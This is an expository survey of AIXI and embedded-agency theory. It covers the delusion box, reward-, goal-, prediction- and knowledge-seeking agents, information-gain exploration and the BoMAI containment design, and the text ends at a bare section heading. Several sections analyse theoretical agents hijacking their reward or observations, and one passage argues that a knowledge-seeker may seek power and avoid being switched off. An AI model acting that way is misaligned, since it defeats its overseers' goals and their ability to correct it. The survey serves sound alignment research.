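# Repairing AIXI or Rebuilding the Theory of Agency: Wireheading, Self-Modification, Death and the Embedded Agent

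## AIXI and the boundary between agent and environment

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and published a book about it in 2005. The agent starts by assuming only that some computer program could generate the world it faces. It assigns a probability to every such program, favoring shorter ones, and revises these probabilities as observations come in. It then takes the actions that bring the most reward on average. No computer can run AIXI because the calculation never finishes, so it serves as a theoretical standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues regard it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

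AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, while a real agent is part of its world. A real agent's memory sits in hardware that can fail, its reward arrives through a mechanism it might reach, and someone can switch it off. Some researchers have responded by altering AIXI one part at a time. Others think the separation of agent from world is itself the defect and have looked for a theory without it. The dispute depends on exactly how AIXI's definition separates the two.

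### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to an action.

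In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds this loop out of two Turing machines, the agent and the environment. They share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape that the other can neither read nor write, and these private tapes are the most literal form of the boundary. The two machines are otherwise nearly symmetrical, and only the reward makes one of them the agent. Hutter justifies this asymmetry on practical grounds, since humans will eventually be the environment and want to dictate what counts as good.

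If the agent knew the true probabilities $\mu$ of the environment's responses to its actions, it could simply calculate the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards under $\mu$ and follow it. The problem is hard when $\mu$ is unknown.

### The universal distribution

AIXI puts a weighted mixture of all the candidates in the place of $\mu$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence; William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The mixture does both. Every program $q$ that reads actions and prints percepts counts as a hypothesis, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind a sequence of percepts $e_{1:t}$, given the actions $a_{1:t}$, is then

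$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The sum runs over exactly those programs that print $e_{1:t}$ when they read $a_{1:t}$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so $\xi$ predicts percepts but not the agent's actions. Ray Solomonoff defined the version without actions in the 1960s as a theory of pure prediction.

AIXI needs no separate mechanism for learning. When a percept arrives that a program did not print, that program drops out of the sum, and its share of the probability goes to the remaining programs in proportion to their weights. This is Bayes's rule for hypotheses that make definite predictions. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of his predictor's squared errors over an infinite run is finite. Up to an additive constant, it is bounded by a multiple of the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$ of the true distribution $\mu$, which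 is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. Hutter extended the convergence result to the case with actions, with an important limitation. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it leaves untried (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

### The choice of an action

With the history up to cycle $t$ fixed, AIXI takes the action

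$$a_t \;:=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl(r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal weight of one course of events up to cycle $m$, the end of the agent's lifetime. The bracket is the reward the agent would collect along that course from now on. Each $\sum_{e}$ sums over the possible percepts, which amounts to taking an expectation. Each $\max_{a}$ picks the best action at that point, given everything the agent would have seen by then. Maximisation and expectation alternate because the agent acts and perceives in turn. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action instead of its value. Versions without a fixed lifetime multiply the reward in cycle $t$ by a discount factor $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum.

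A toy case shows both halves at work. Suppose that only two programs remain, A of ten bits and B of eleven, and that the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The rewards are these:

| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | ½ | 0 |
| Environment B | ½ | 1 |

The weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-11}$, a ratio of two to one, so A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3. For an agent with a horizon of one cycle, the expected reward is ½ for action 0 and 1/3 for action 1, so it takes action 0.

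With three cycles, an agent that opens with action 1 learns from the first reward which environment it is in. A reward of 1 eliminates A, so the agent repeats action 1 and ends with 3. A reward of 0 eliminates B, so it switches to action 0 for the two remaining cycles and ends with 1. Its expected total is $\tfrac13\cdot 3+\tfrac23\cdot 1=\tfrac53$. If it opens with action 0, it receives ½ in either environment, and its probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3. Taking action 0 in both remaining cycles then yields 1. Trying action 1 next has the same expected yield, $\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=1$, so the expected total is $\tfrac32$ either way. AIXI therefore opens with action 1, although that action has the lower expected immediate reward. It explores without any added reward for curiosity, because the inner maximisations already take into account what it would have learned by then.

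Exploration helps only where mistakes are reversible. In Hutter's HeavenHell example, the first action leads to either reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and the action that leads to reward 1 in one of the two possible environments leads to reward 0 in the other. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it receives its first percept, after it has already made the choice. No policy can do well in both environments, so no agent, including AIXI, can perform as well in every environment as an agent that knows the environment from the start. Death and damaging self-modification pose the same problem because the agent can't undo them.

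Hutter proves a weaker result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and strictly better in one. Leike and Hutter later greatly weakened the significance of this result by showing that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. They also examined the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language that determines how long each program is. Changing the language adds only a constant number of errors in pure prediction, but it can make AIXI perform very badly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that puts great weight on environments in which any departure from some given policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected reward does not fall too close to zero, and never gathers the evidence that would correct its beliefs.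 AIXI is thus optimal only on average, relative to a chosen weighting of environments.

### Semimeasures and the class of environments

Some programs print a few percepts and then stop, or loop for ever without printing the next one. No procedure can weed all of them out, since that would require solving the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. They stay in the mixture, and as a result the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. A function with this tolerance is a semimeasure. For a string of symbols $x$ and its one-symbol extensions $xa$, it satisfies

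$$\nu(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{a}\nu(xa),$$

where an ordinary probability measure would have equality. If the next percept is 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is the semimeasure loss at that step. Leike and Hutter mention that one may read it as the chance that the environment ends, or that the agent dies, but add that nothing in their own results hangs on the reading.

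The mixture $\xi$ is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. One can run all programs side by side and add $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to a running total each time another program $q$ turns out to print the right percepts. The total never falls, and it approaches the true value of $\xi$, but one never learns how far it still has to rise.

These two notions give the exact hypothesis class. It contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure over percepts, given actions, that is "chronological", which means that a percept never depends on actions still to come. Random environments are in it along with deterministic ones. With $\mathcal M$ for the class and weights such as $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the environment $\nu$, the mixture becomes

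$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

This agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor, and $\xi$ is itself a member of $\mathcal M$.

A Bayesian agent can generally be sure of learning well only if its hypotheses include the true environment, a condition called realizability, or a grain of truth. The class $\mathcal M$ is so large that this condition seems to exclude almost nothing. If physics is computable, every physical process seems to belong to $\mathcal M$.

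### Why AIXI is harder to compute than its environments

AIXI falls outside the class, and the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks functions by how uncomputable they are, helps explain why. The lowest level, $\Delta^0_1$, contains the computable functions, which a program can compute outright. The next, $\Delta^0_2$, adds the limit-computable functions, for which a program produces a series of provisional answers that converge to the right one but never indicates when an answer is close enough. Beyond that level, starting with $\Delta^0_3$, an ordinary program is not enough even in the limit, and computing the function requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that decides whether any given program stops.

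*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) placed AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy. The probability of the next percept given the past is only limit computable, because it is a ratio of two quantities that can only be approximated from below. Choosing an action is harder still. Either of two tied actions will do, but it is hard to determine that they are tied. In the toy case the tie was obvious, since both continuations had a value of exactly 1. AIXI's values are limits of approximations, and when two approximations keep getting closer, the agent can't tell at any finite stage whether their limits are equal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that if the optimal value is computable at level $\Delta^0_n$, there is an optimal policy at level $\Delta^0_{n+1}$.

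Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an infinite lifetime adds a second difficulty, because its value function assumes that the percepts never end. Under that definition AIXI is not limit computable, so no program can approximate it, even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with a recursive one, which calculates the value cycle by cycle and lowers the upper bound to $\Delta^0_3$. An agent that only has to come within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best value is limit computable, because it doesn't have to resolve near-ties. For the exactly optimal agent under the recursive definition, they prove only that AIXI is not computable, and the proof holds for a particular choice of universal machine.

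That weaker bound is enough to exclude AIXI from its own hypothesis class. A deterministic policy picks one action for each history, and such a policy is lower semicomputable only if it is computable. AIXI therefore gives no weight to an environment that contains a machine running AIXI, or to one that contains a second AIXI as a rival or partner, so realizability fails when the agent is part of the world.

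Limiting the agent's resources does not obviously close the gap. Hutter defined a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which does at least as well, by his measure, as any agent whose program has at most $l$ bits and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle. But AIXI*tl* itself takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, far more than any of those programs.

### Replacing reward with any utility

Much of the later work keeps AIXI's way of learning and changes only what the agent wants. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, supply the usual notation. Their agent has a prior $\rho$ over environments, a utility function $u$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history $h$, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ that fixes how much utility at step $k$ counts for an agent deciding at step $t$. (This $w$ has nothing to do with the weights $w_\nu$ above.) They write $o$ for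 the whole percept and $|h|$ for the length of the history. The agent takes the action $a$ that maximises $v_t(ha)$, where

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),\qquad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha).$$

The left-hand equation averages over what might happen after an action. The right-hand equation adds the utility of the history so far to the value of the best continuation. AIXI is the special case in which $\rho$ is $\xi$, $u(h)$ is the latest reward, and $w(t,k)$ equals 1 for the next $m$ steps and 0 after them. Here $m$ is the length of a window that moves with the agent, whereas Hutter's $m$ was a fixed last cycle. A goal-seeking agent has $u(h)=1$ at the step where its observations first satisfy some goal, and 0 otherwise. Its horizon function, $w(t,k)=2^{t-k}$, halves the value of success with every step of delay, so the agent prefers to reach the goal early.

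Many choices of $u$ are possible, but each takes only the history as its argument, so the agent can value only patterns in its own actions and percepts. The mathematics was also somewhat loose for a long time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Orseau's setting suggested a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously, and aims to fill that gap.

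### Four assumptions in one boundary

AIXI's boundary between agent and environment involves at least four assumptions that cause different problems, although it is often treated as a single mistake. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is running his brain. The comparison is apt, but it does not distinguish the four assumptions.

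The inner maximisations in AIXI's formula assume that nothing outside can alter the agent's policy and that the same maximiser, with its program intact, will act in cycle $t+1$. In Hutter's model the private work tape guarantees this, but physical hardware does not. An agent may rewrite its own code, other parts of the world may rewrite it, or interference may make the action carried out differ from the one chosen (action corruption). AIXI also cannot represent an object falling on its computer as an event that would change how it chooses, which is the root of the anvil problem.

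AIXI takes the reward channel as given. The reward $r_t$ arrives as part of the percept, and nothing in the formula ties it to the task it was meant to measure. An agent that can seize control of the signal therefore has no reason, by its own standard, to continue the task, a problem known as wireheading. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, recall the laboratory rats of the 1950s that repeatedly pressed a lever wired to the reward circuitry of their brains rather than eat. Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, extends the problem from reward to everything the agent perceives.

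AIXI can compute without limit between one percept and the next. This puts it higher in the computability hierarchy than its own hypotheses, so it cannot model itself or its equals. The theory also gives no guidance on when to stop deliberating. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a further consequence: unlimited resources let AIXI keep a perfect record of its history, whereas a real agent's memory is part of the environment and can be changed by it. The agent's policy might then remain intact but act on a false history.

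In the AIXI formula, a percept follows every action up to a horizon that the designer sets and no event can bring forward, so the agent cannot end early. Death therefore has to be represented indirectly, for example as a long run of zero rewards or as probability missing from a semimeasure, and whether the agent avoids or seeks death can depend on the representation. Hutter's original infinite-horizon value excludes death altogether because it requires that percepts never cease.

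A model can drop some of these assumptions and keep the others. In the first part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the agent tamper with its inputs but keep its code out of reach. In the second part, they move the code into the environment, which can then read and overwrite it. An external, infinitely fast device still executes whatever code is there.

### Patching and reformulating

One response is to patch AIXI by keeping the loop, the mixture and the maximisation, and changing the utility function, the prior or the policy to remove a particular problem. *AIXI Agent foundations*, the introduction to a series of essays on the forum LessWrong, proposes doing this systematically. It argues that the informal complaints about AIXI should be turned into precise statements within the theory, and its author expects that many of the faults can also be repaired there, or never arise in practice.

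The other response is to reformulate the theory, starting from a world that contains the agent and recovering notions such as action, percept and choice from inside it, as far as they can be recovered. In the most extreme model of this kind that Wyeth and Hutter review, also by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. It has no private tape, and the universe computes its next action from those bits.

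## The delusion box and the knowledge-seeking agent

AIXI's utility function is the easiest part of the model to replace. In 2011 Ring and Orseau tried four utility functions on an agent that can tamper with its own inputs. They started from a familiar problem in robotics. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, but the robot can earn the most reward by driving in circles. Wireheading is a similar shortcut, available to an agent with more control over its surroundings.

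### An environment with a filter

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains the world in which the designer wants the task done. Between that world and the agent sits the delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before they arrive. In cycle $t$ the inner environment produces a percept $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

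$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the box runs. The agent itself writes this program. Each of its actions has two components, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The box executes $d_t$, and the inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ without access to $d_t$. At first the box runs the identity program, which passes everything on unchanged.

Suppose the inner environment is a maze that returns a camera image and a reward of 0.2. The agent can program the box to pass on the image but replace the reward with 1, or to discard both and show a blank screen forever. The maze and the box together take an action and return a percept, as every environment does, so AIXI as defined already includes worlds with delusion boxes among its hypotheses.

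The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two components. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to assign the existence of the box a probability, $P(DB)$, as high as each argument needs. This restricts their results to agents that have found the box, and AIXI can stop exploring too early and never find it. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments". They give proofs where they can but claim no full theorems.

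### The reward-seeking agent

The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, as in AIXI. Statement 1 is that this agent will use the delusion box. The argument is based on a comparison of two bounds on the agent's expected reward per step.

If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it receives 1 at every step in a world that contains a box. In a world without one, the attempt might earn nothing. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P(DB)$. Now let $r$ be the reward that the agent expects from leaving the box alone in a world that contains one. In a world without a box it can earn at most 1, so leaving the box alone is worth at most $P(DB)\cdot r + 1 - P(DB)$. The agent uses the box at the latest when the first bound exceeds the second:

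$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,r + 1 - P(DB)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. For $r=0.9$ it is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. An agent that already earns a high reward has less to gain, so it needs to be more certain that the box exists.

The true switching point may come much earlier, because both bounds are biased against using the box. If ordinary work earns $r$ in worlds with and without a box, the condition is only $P(DB)>r$, which gives 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. If a useless box program also loses no reward, because the other half of the action still has its usual effect, any positive probability is enough.

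More careful reasoning does not help either. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau remark that it would use the box too. The improvement it proves would be an increase in the same corruptible reward.

### Goals and predictions

The goal-seeking agent loses half the value of success with every step of delay. Since its goal is a condition on observations, it can succeed by producing the right ones. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that meets the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps that real success takes, which is at least $n$. Faking success is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$, and real success is worth at most $2^{-l}$. Statement 2 therefore has the agent use the box at the latest when

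$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

If one observation can meet the goal and the real task takes eleven steps, the threshold is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. When the real task is long, the halving makes this agent far easier to tempt than the reward-seeker. If faking takes as long as the task, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to cheat.

According to Statement 3, the prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box, even though prediction looks like a safer aim because it seems to require attention to the world. This agent receives utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. Its predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it settles on an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Learning that the world contains a delusion box is much easier than learning everything about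 the world behind it. If all the environments with a box together have weight $2^{-10}$, and the true one has weight $2^{-500}$, the agent needs about ten errors to learn that there is a box and about five hundred to identify the true environment. Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to print a predictable sequence and never makes another error.

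Some of these agents lose more information than others when they use the box. The reward-seeker has to overwrite only the reward and can let the rest of the percept through. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information from the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real environment. This becomes dangerous once the environment can also change their code.

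### Why the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone

The fourth agent has the utility function $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history $h$. A percept that rules out many programs lowers $\rho(h)$ and raises the agent's utility. These utilities lie between $-1$ and 0 rather than 0 and 1, but adding 1 to all of them wouldn't change the agent's choices. The horizon function counts only the state of knowledge exactly $m$ steps ahead, so the agent will accept uninformative steps if they lead to a more informative position.

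Suppose that eight programs of equal weight remain. All of them contain a delusion box, and they differ only in the next three bits that the inner environment will produce. If the agent sets the box to print three zeros, all eight programs predict three zeros, so none is eliminated and $\rho(h)$ does not change. If the agent leaves the box on its identity program, each bit eliminates half of the remaining programs. After three steps one program remains, and $\rho(h)$ falls to an eighth of its original value.

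The argument for Statement 4 generalizes this. An agent that permanently replaces its percepts can learn at most that it lives in some world with a box, so it cannot bring $\rho(h)$ below the combined weight of all such worlds. The true environment is one of these worlds and weighs less than all of them together, so the agent can lower $\rho(h)$ further by letting the inner environment's output through.

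In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau explained the intuition that an agent can easily fake a reward but cannot add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows what it would add. He suspected, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot fake in this way. Knowledge-seeking also removes the usual conflict between exploring the world and exploiting what one already knows, because exploring is the agent's whole task.

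Statement 4 is more cautious than this intuition, claiming only that the agent will not *consistently* use the box. Occasional use makes sense, since the agent learns what the box does by trying a few programs. Using a program that only inverts every bit would lose no information, because the agent can undo the inversion. The statement also concerns an idealised version of the agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment and uses $\rho$ only to measure its gain. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but do not prove it.

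Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* develops the deterministic case further. He places the agent halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, since it values only what it learns but chooses actions to learn it. He proves that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value it achieves, by its own standard of knowledge, converges to the best value achievable in the true environment. AIXI has no comparable guarantee for reward.

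### Noise that looks like knowledge

The first definition works only if the world is deterministic. The agent's hypotheses are then programs that output definite percepts, so none of them can represent a fair coin. Different programs predict different sequences of heads and tails, so every toss eliminates about half of the remaining weight. This counts as gaining knowledge, even though it doesn't help the agent predict the next toss. Orseau told Muehlhauser that such an agent could stare at a detuned television forever, and conceded that one might well call this self-delusion.

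This weakness also affects Statement 4. The agent learns nothing from the box as long as it knows what its own program will print. If the box had a source of random numbers, a one-line program could fill the agent's percepts with static and lower $\rho(h)$ at every step. The agent would then have a reason to use the box permanently.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define an entropy-seeking agent that has the same fault. For one action $a$ after a history $h$, with a horizon of one step, the agent maximises

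$$H(ha) = -\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\log_2 \xi(e\mid ha),$$

which is the Shannon entropy of the next percept, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about it. The entropy is 0 bits if the percept is certain and 1 bit if two percepts are equally likely. With a longer horizon, the sum runs over whole sequences of percepts. The static on a detuned screen has high entropy however long the agent has watched it.

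Semimeasures cause a further difficulty. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally probable environments, each of which returns a percept or ends. After action $\alpha$, the first environment returns 0 with probability 0.1, and the second returns 1 with probability 0.1. After action $\beta$, both return 0 with probability 0.5. Only $\alpha$ can help the agent tell the environments apart, but the formula gives $\alpha$ a value of about 0.432 and $\beta$ a value of 0.5, so the agent takes $\beta$ and learns nothing. Because the probability that the world ends distorts the sum, Leike and Hutter rescale the probabilities of the possible percepts to add up to one. Action $\alpha$ then has a value of 1 bit and $\beta$ a value of 0, so the agent takes $\alpha$. Rescaling does not remove the attraction of static, however, since the probabilities of a fair coin already add up to one.

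### Information gain

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the definition by measuring how much a percept changes the agent's beliefs. Their agent, KL-KSA, is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Let $w_\nu(h)$ be the probability that the agent gives to environment $\nu$ after history $h$. The information gain from a percept $e$ that follows action $a$ is

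$$IG(e\mid ha)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu(hae)\,\log_2\frac{w_\nu(hae)}{w_\nu(h)}.$$

This is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after the percept and its beliefs before it. It is never negative, and it is zero when the percept leaves every belief unchanged. The agent cannot choose its percepts, so it maximises the expected gain. By Bayes's rule, the expected gain from a single action equals

$$\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,IG(e\mid ha)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}.$$

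The right-hand side measures how far the individual environments' predictions differ from the mixture's prediction. If every environment predicts a fair coin, the mixture does too, and the expected gain is zero.

Splitting the logarithm into two parts shows how the repair is related to the entropy-seeking agent:

$$\text{expected gain}=H(ha)-\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,H_\nu(ha),$$

where $H_\nu(ha)$ is the entropy of the next percept under environment $\nu$ alone. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. In deterministic environments this term is zero, and the two agents value an action equally. In random environments it removes exactly the part of the entropy that comes from noise.

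For example, the agent might have a choice between watching static, which is a fair coin flip under every hypothesis, and pressing a switch. It assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the switch turns on a light and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the switch does nothing.

| Action | Entropy of the next percept | Average entropy within each hypothesis | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
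| Watch static | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Press the switch | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent watches static, and does so again in the next cycle because watching has not changed the entropy it expects from each option. The information-seeking agent presses the switch, learns which hypothesis is true and has no reason to press it again. Orseau expected the information-seeking agent to do better even in deterministic worlds, by leaving one source of information to explore elsewhere and returning to it later.

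### What the agent learns, and what the proof assumes

The information available to the agent is finite. If $\mu$ is the true environment and $w_\mu$ its prior weight, the mixture $\xi$ assigns the percepts at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns them. The expected divergence between the predictions of $\mu$ and those of $\xi$, summed over the agent's lifetime, is therefore at most $-\log_2 w_\mu$. With the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, this bound is $K(\mu)$ bits, the counterpart of Solomonoff's bound for pure prediction.

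AIXI satisfies this bound too, but only for the actions it takes. An information-seeking agent also looks for actions about which its hypotheses still make different predictions. If some untried plan would clearly separate the true environment from the rest of the mixture, that plan has a high expected information gain, and the agent carries out either that plan or one with a higher gain. When even the best plan has an expected gain close to zero, the plausible hypotheses must make the same predictions about every plan within the agent's horizon. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns the true environment in the sense that it comes to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter report that the value of its policy also converges to the optimal value in every deterministic computable environment.

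The result covers only the courses of action still open to the agent. If an early choice permanently ruled out others, the agent may never learn where they would have led. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and their toy experiments agree with the theory. This answers Orseau's own objection that an agent that only wanted to predict all its possible futures could enter a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, and then predict perfectly. An information-seeking agent gives such a move no value, because it would have nothing left to learn inside the trap. But the agent recognises traps only through its hypotheses, so it can still enter one to which it assigned a low probability.

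The convergence result also requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class, which the new utility function does not guarantee. Leike and Hutter place optimal knowledge-seeking policies at level $\Delta^0_3$ of the arithmetical hierarchy, the same upper bound they gave for AIXI, and they expect that no one can lower it. Policies within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum are limit computable, again as for AIXI. A world that contains the knowledge-seeker's own computer therefore raises the same difficulty as before. Orseau and colleagues change what the agent values but keep the loop of actions and percepts, the unlimited computation and the protected policy.

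### A goal that no designer chose

The knowledge-seeking agent is safe from the delusion box because its utility contains nothing that the box can fake. For the same reason, a designer cannot tell it what to do. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, argues that such agents are worth studying because they don't depend on arbitrary rewards, since knowledge is objective once the hypothesis class and the prior are fixed. Orseau likewise presents the agent as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher.

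This is an advantage if the aim is an autonomous learner, but the agent would be much less useful to someone who wants a cure for a disease. It would study the disease only while the disease was informative, and it would not prefer experiments that cure patients to equally informative ones that kill them. If it discovered a treatment, it would have no reason to give it to anyone whose response it could already predict. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable basis for an artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that it alone behaves as designed. That is true, but the agent is designed only to seek knowledge.

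The agent can still be dangerous even though it has no external goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) examines agents with a bonus for empowerment, which is roughly how much control an agent's actions give it over what it later perceives. Such an agent prefers a region where it has many possible actions and incomplete knowledge to one where it has few actions and less information. The paper concludes that an agent can seek power because of an intrinsic motive like this one, as well as because power is useful for other ends. KL-KSA has no empowerment bonus, so the result applies to it only by analogy. But it may have similar reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off, since having more possible actions usually allows more experiments and an agent learns nothing further once it is off.

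If a designer adds reward to information gain to restore the agent's goal, the delusion box becomes attractive again. The agent can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and pass on all other observations. It then collects the maximum reward while still learning about the world, and loses only the information that the reward carried. The protection therefore depends on knowledge being the agent's only aim. A designer who wants the agent to do something else has to connect its utility function to the world in another way, as the proposals for utility over world states and for learned values try to do.

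### Curiosity as a part of reward-seeking agents

Most later work adopts the knowledge-seeking agent's method of exploration but not its immunity to the delusion box. AIXI explores too little to overcome a bad prior, and information gain gives a principled way to decide when more exploration is worthwhile.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp alternates between seeking information and maximising reward. If the best plan is expected to yield more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a threshold that falls towards zero over time, the agent follows an information-seeking policy for a whole block of steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy that maximises expected reward under $\xi$. Since the supply of information is limited, the share of steps spent exploring shrinks towards zero. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from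 the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, including random ones. Leike and Hutter construct a limit computable version that uses nearly optimal policies in both phases and keeps this guarantee.

The guarantee requires the agent's effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. This horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, so its growth depends on how the agent discounts the future. Geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, meets the condition because the horizon stays constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to age under power discounting, so the condition fails.

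Asymptotic optimality also does not guarantee safety. The definition compares the agent's reward with the best reward still available given its history. An agent that has destroyed its own prospects meets this standard, because no policy could now do better. Where mistakes can be irreversible, thorough exploration can therefore ruin an agent even though it satisfies the definition.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) strengthens the guarantee so that the shortfall itself, not just its average, goes to zero. The proof that the agent's exploration dies out adds up its expected information gains and relies on a bound from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter. Interest in such methods was also practical. According to *Exploration Potential* (2016), the best deep reinforcement learning systems of the time still explored by occasionally taking a random action. That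 works badly in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before getting any reward. The paper lists information gain among the more sophisticated alternatives and cites the work of Orseau and colleagues as one example.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use information gain in an agent that they designed specifically to resist reward hijacking. Their agent, BoMAI, works in episodes. Before each one it calculates the expected information gain $IG$ from letting a human mentor choose the actions, counting what it would learn about both the world and the mentor's policy. It then hands over control with probability

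$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\, IG\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. The expected information from an episode is at least $p$ times $IG$, which is proportional to $p^2$ whenever $p$ is below 1. Since the total information is finite, the sum of the squared probabilities is finite as well, and the agent asks for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy.

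The BoMAI paper cites Ring and Orseau for the claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into reward hijacking, but it does not rely on curiosity to prevent this. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door to leave. Any power the agent gained over the outside world would come too late to affect that reward.

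## Utility over the world and learned values as cures for wireheading

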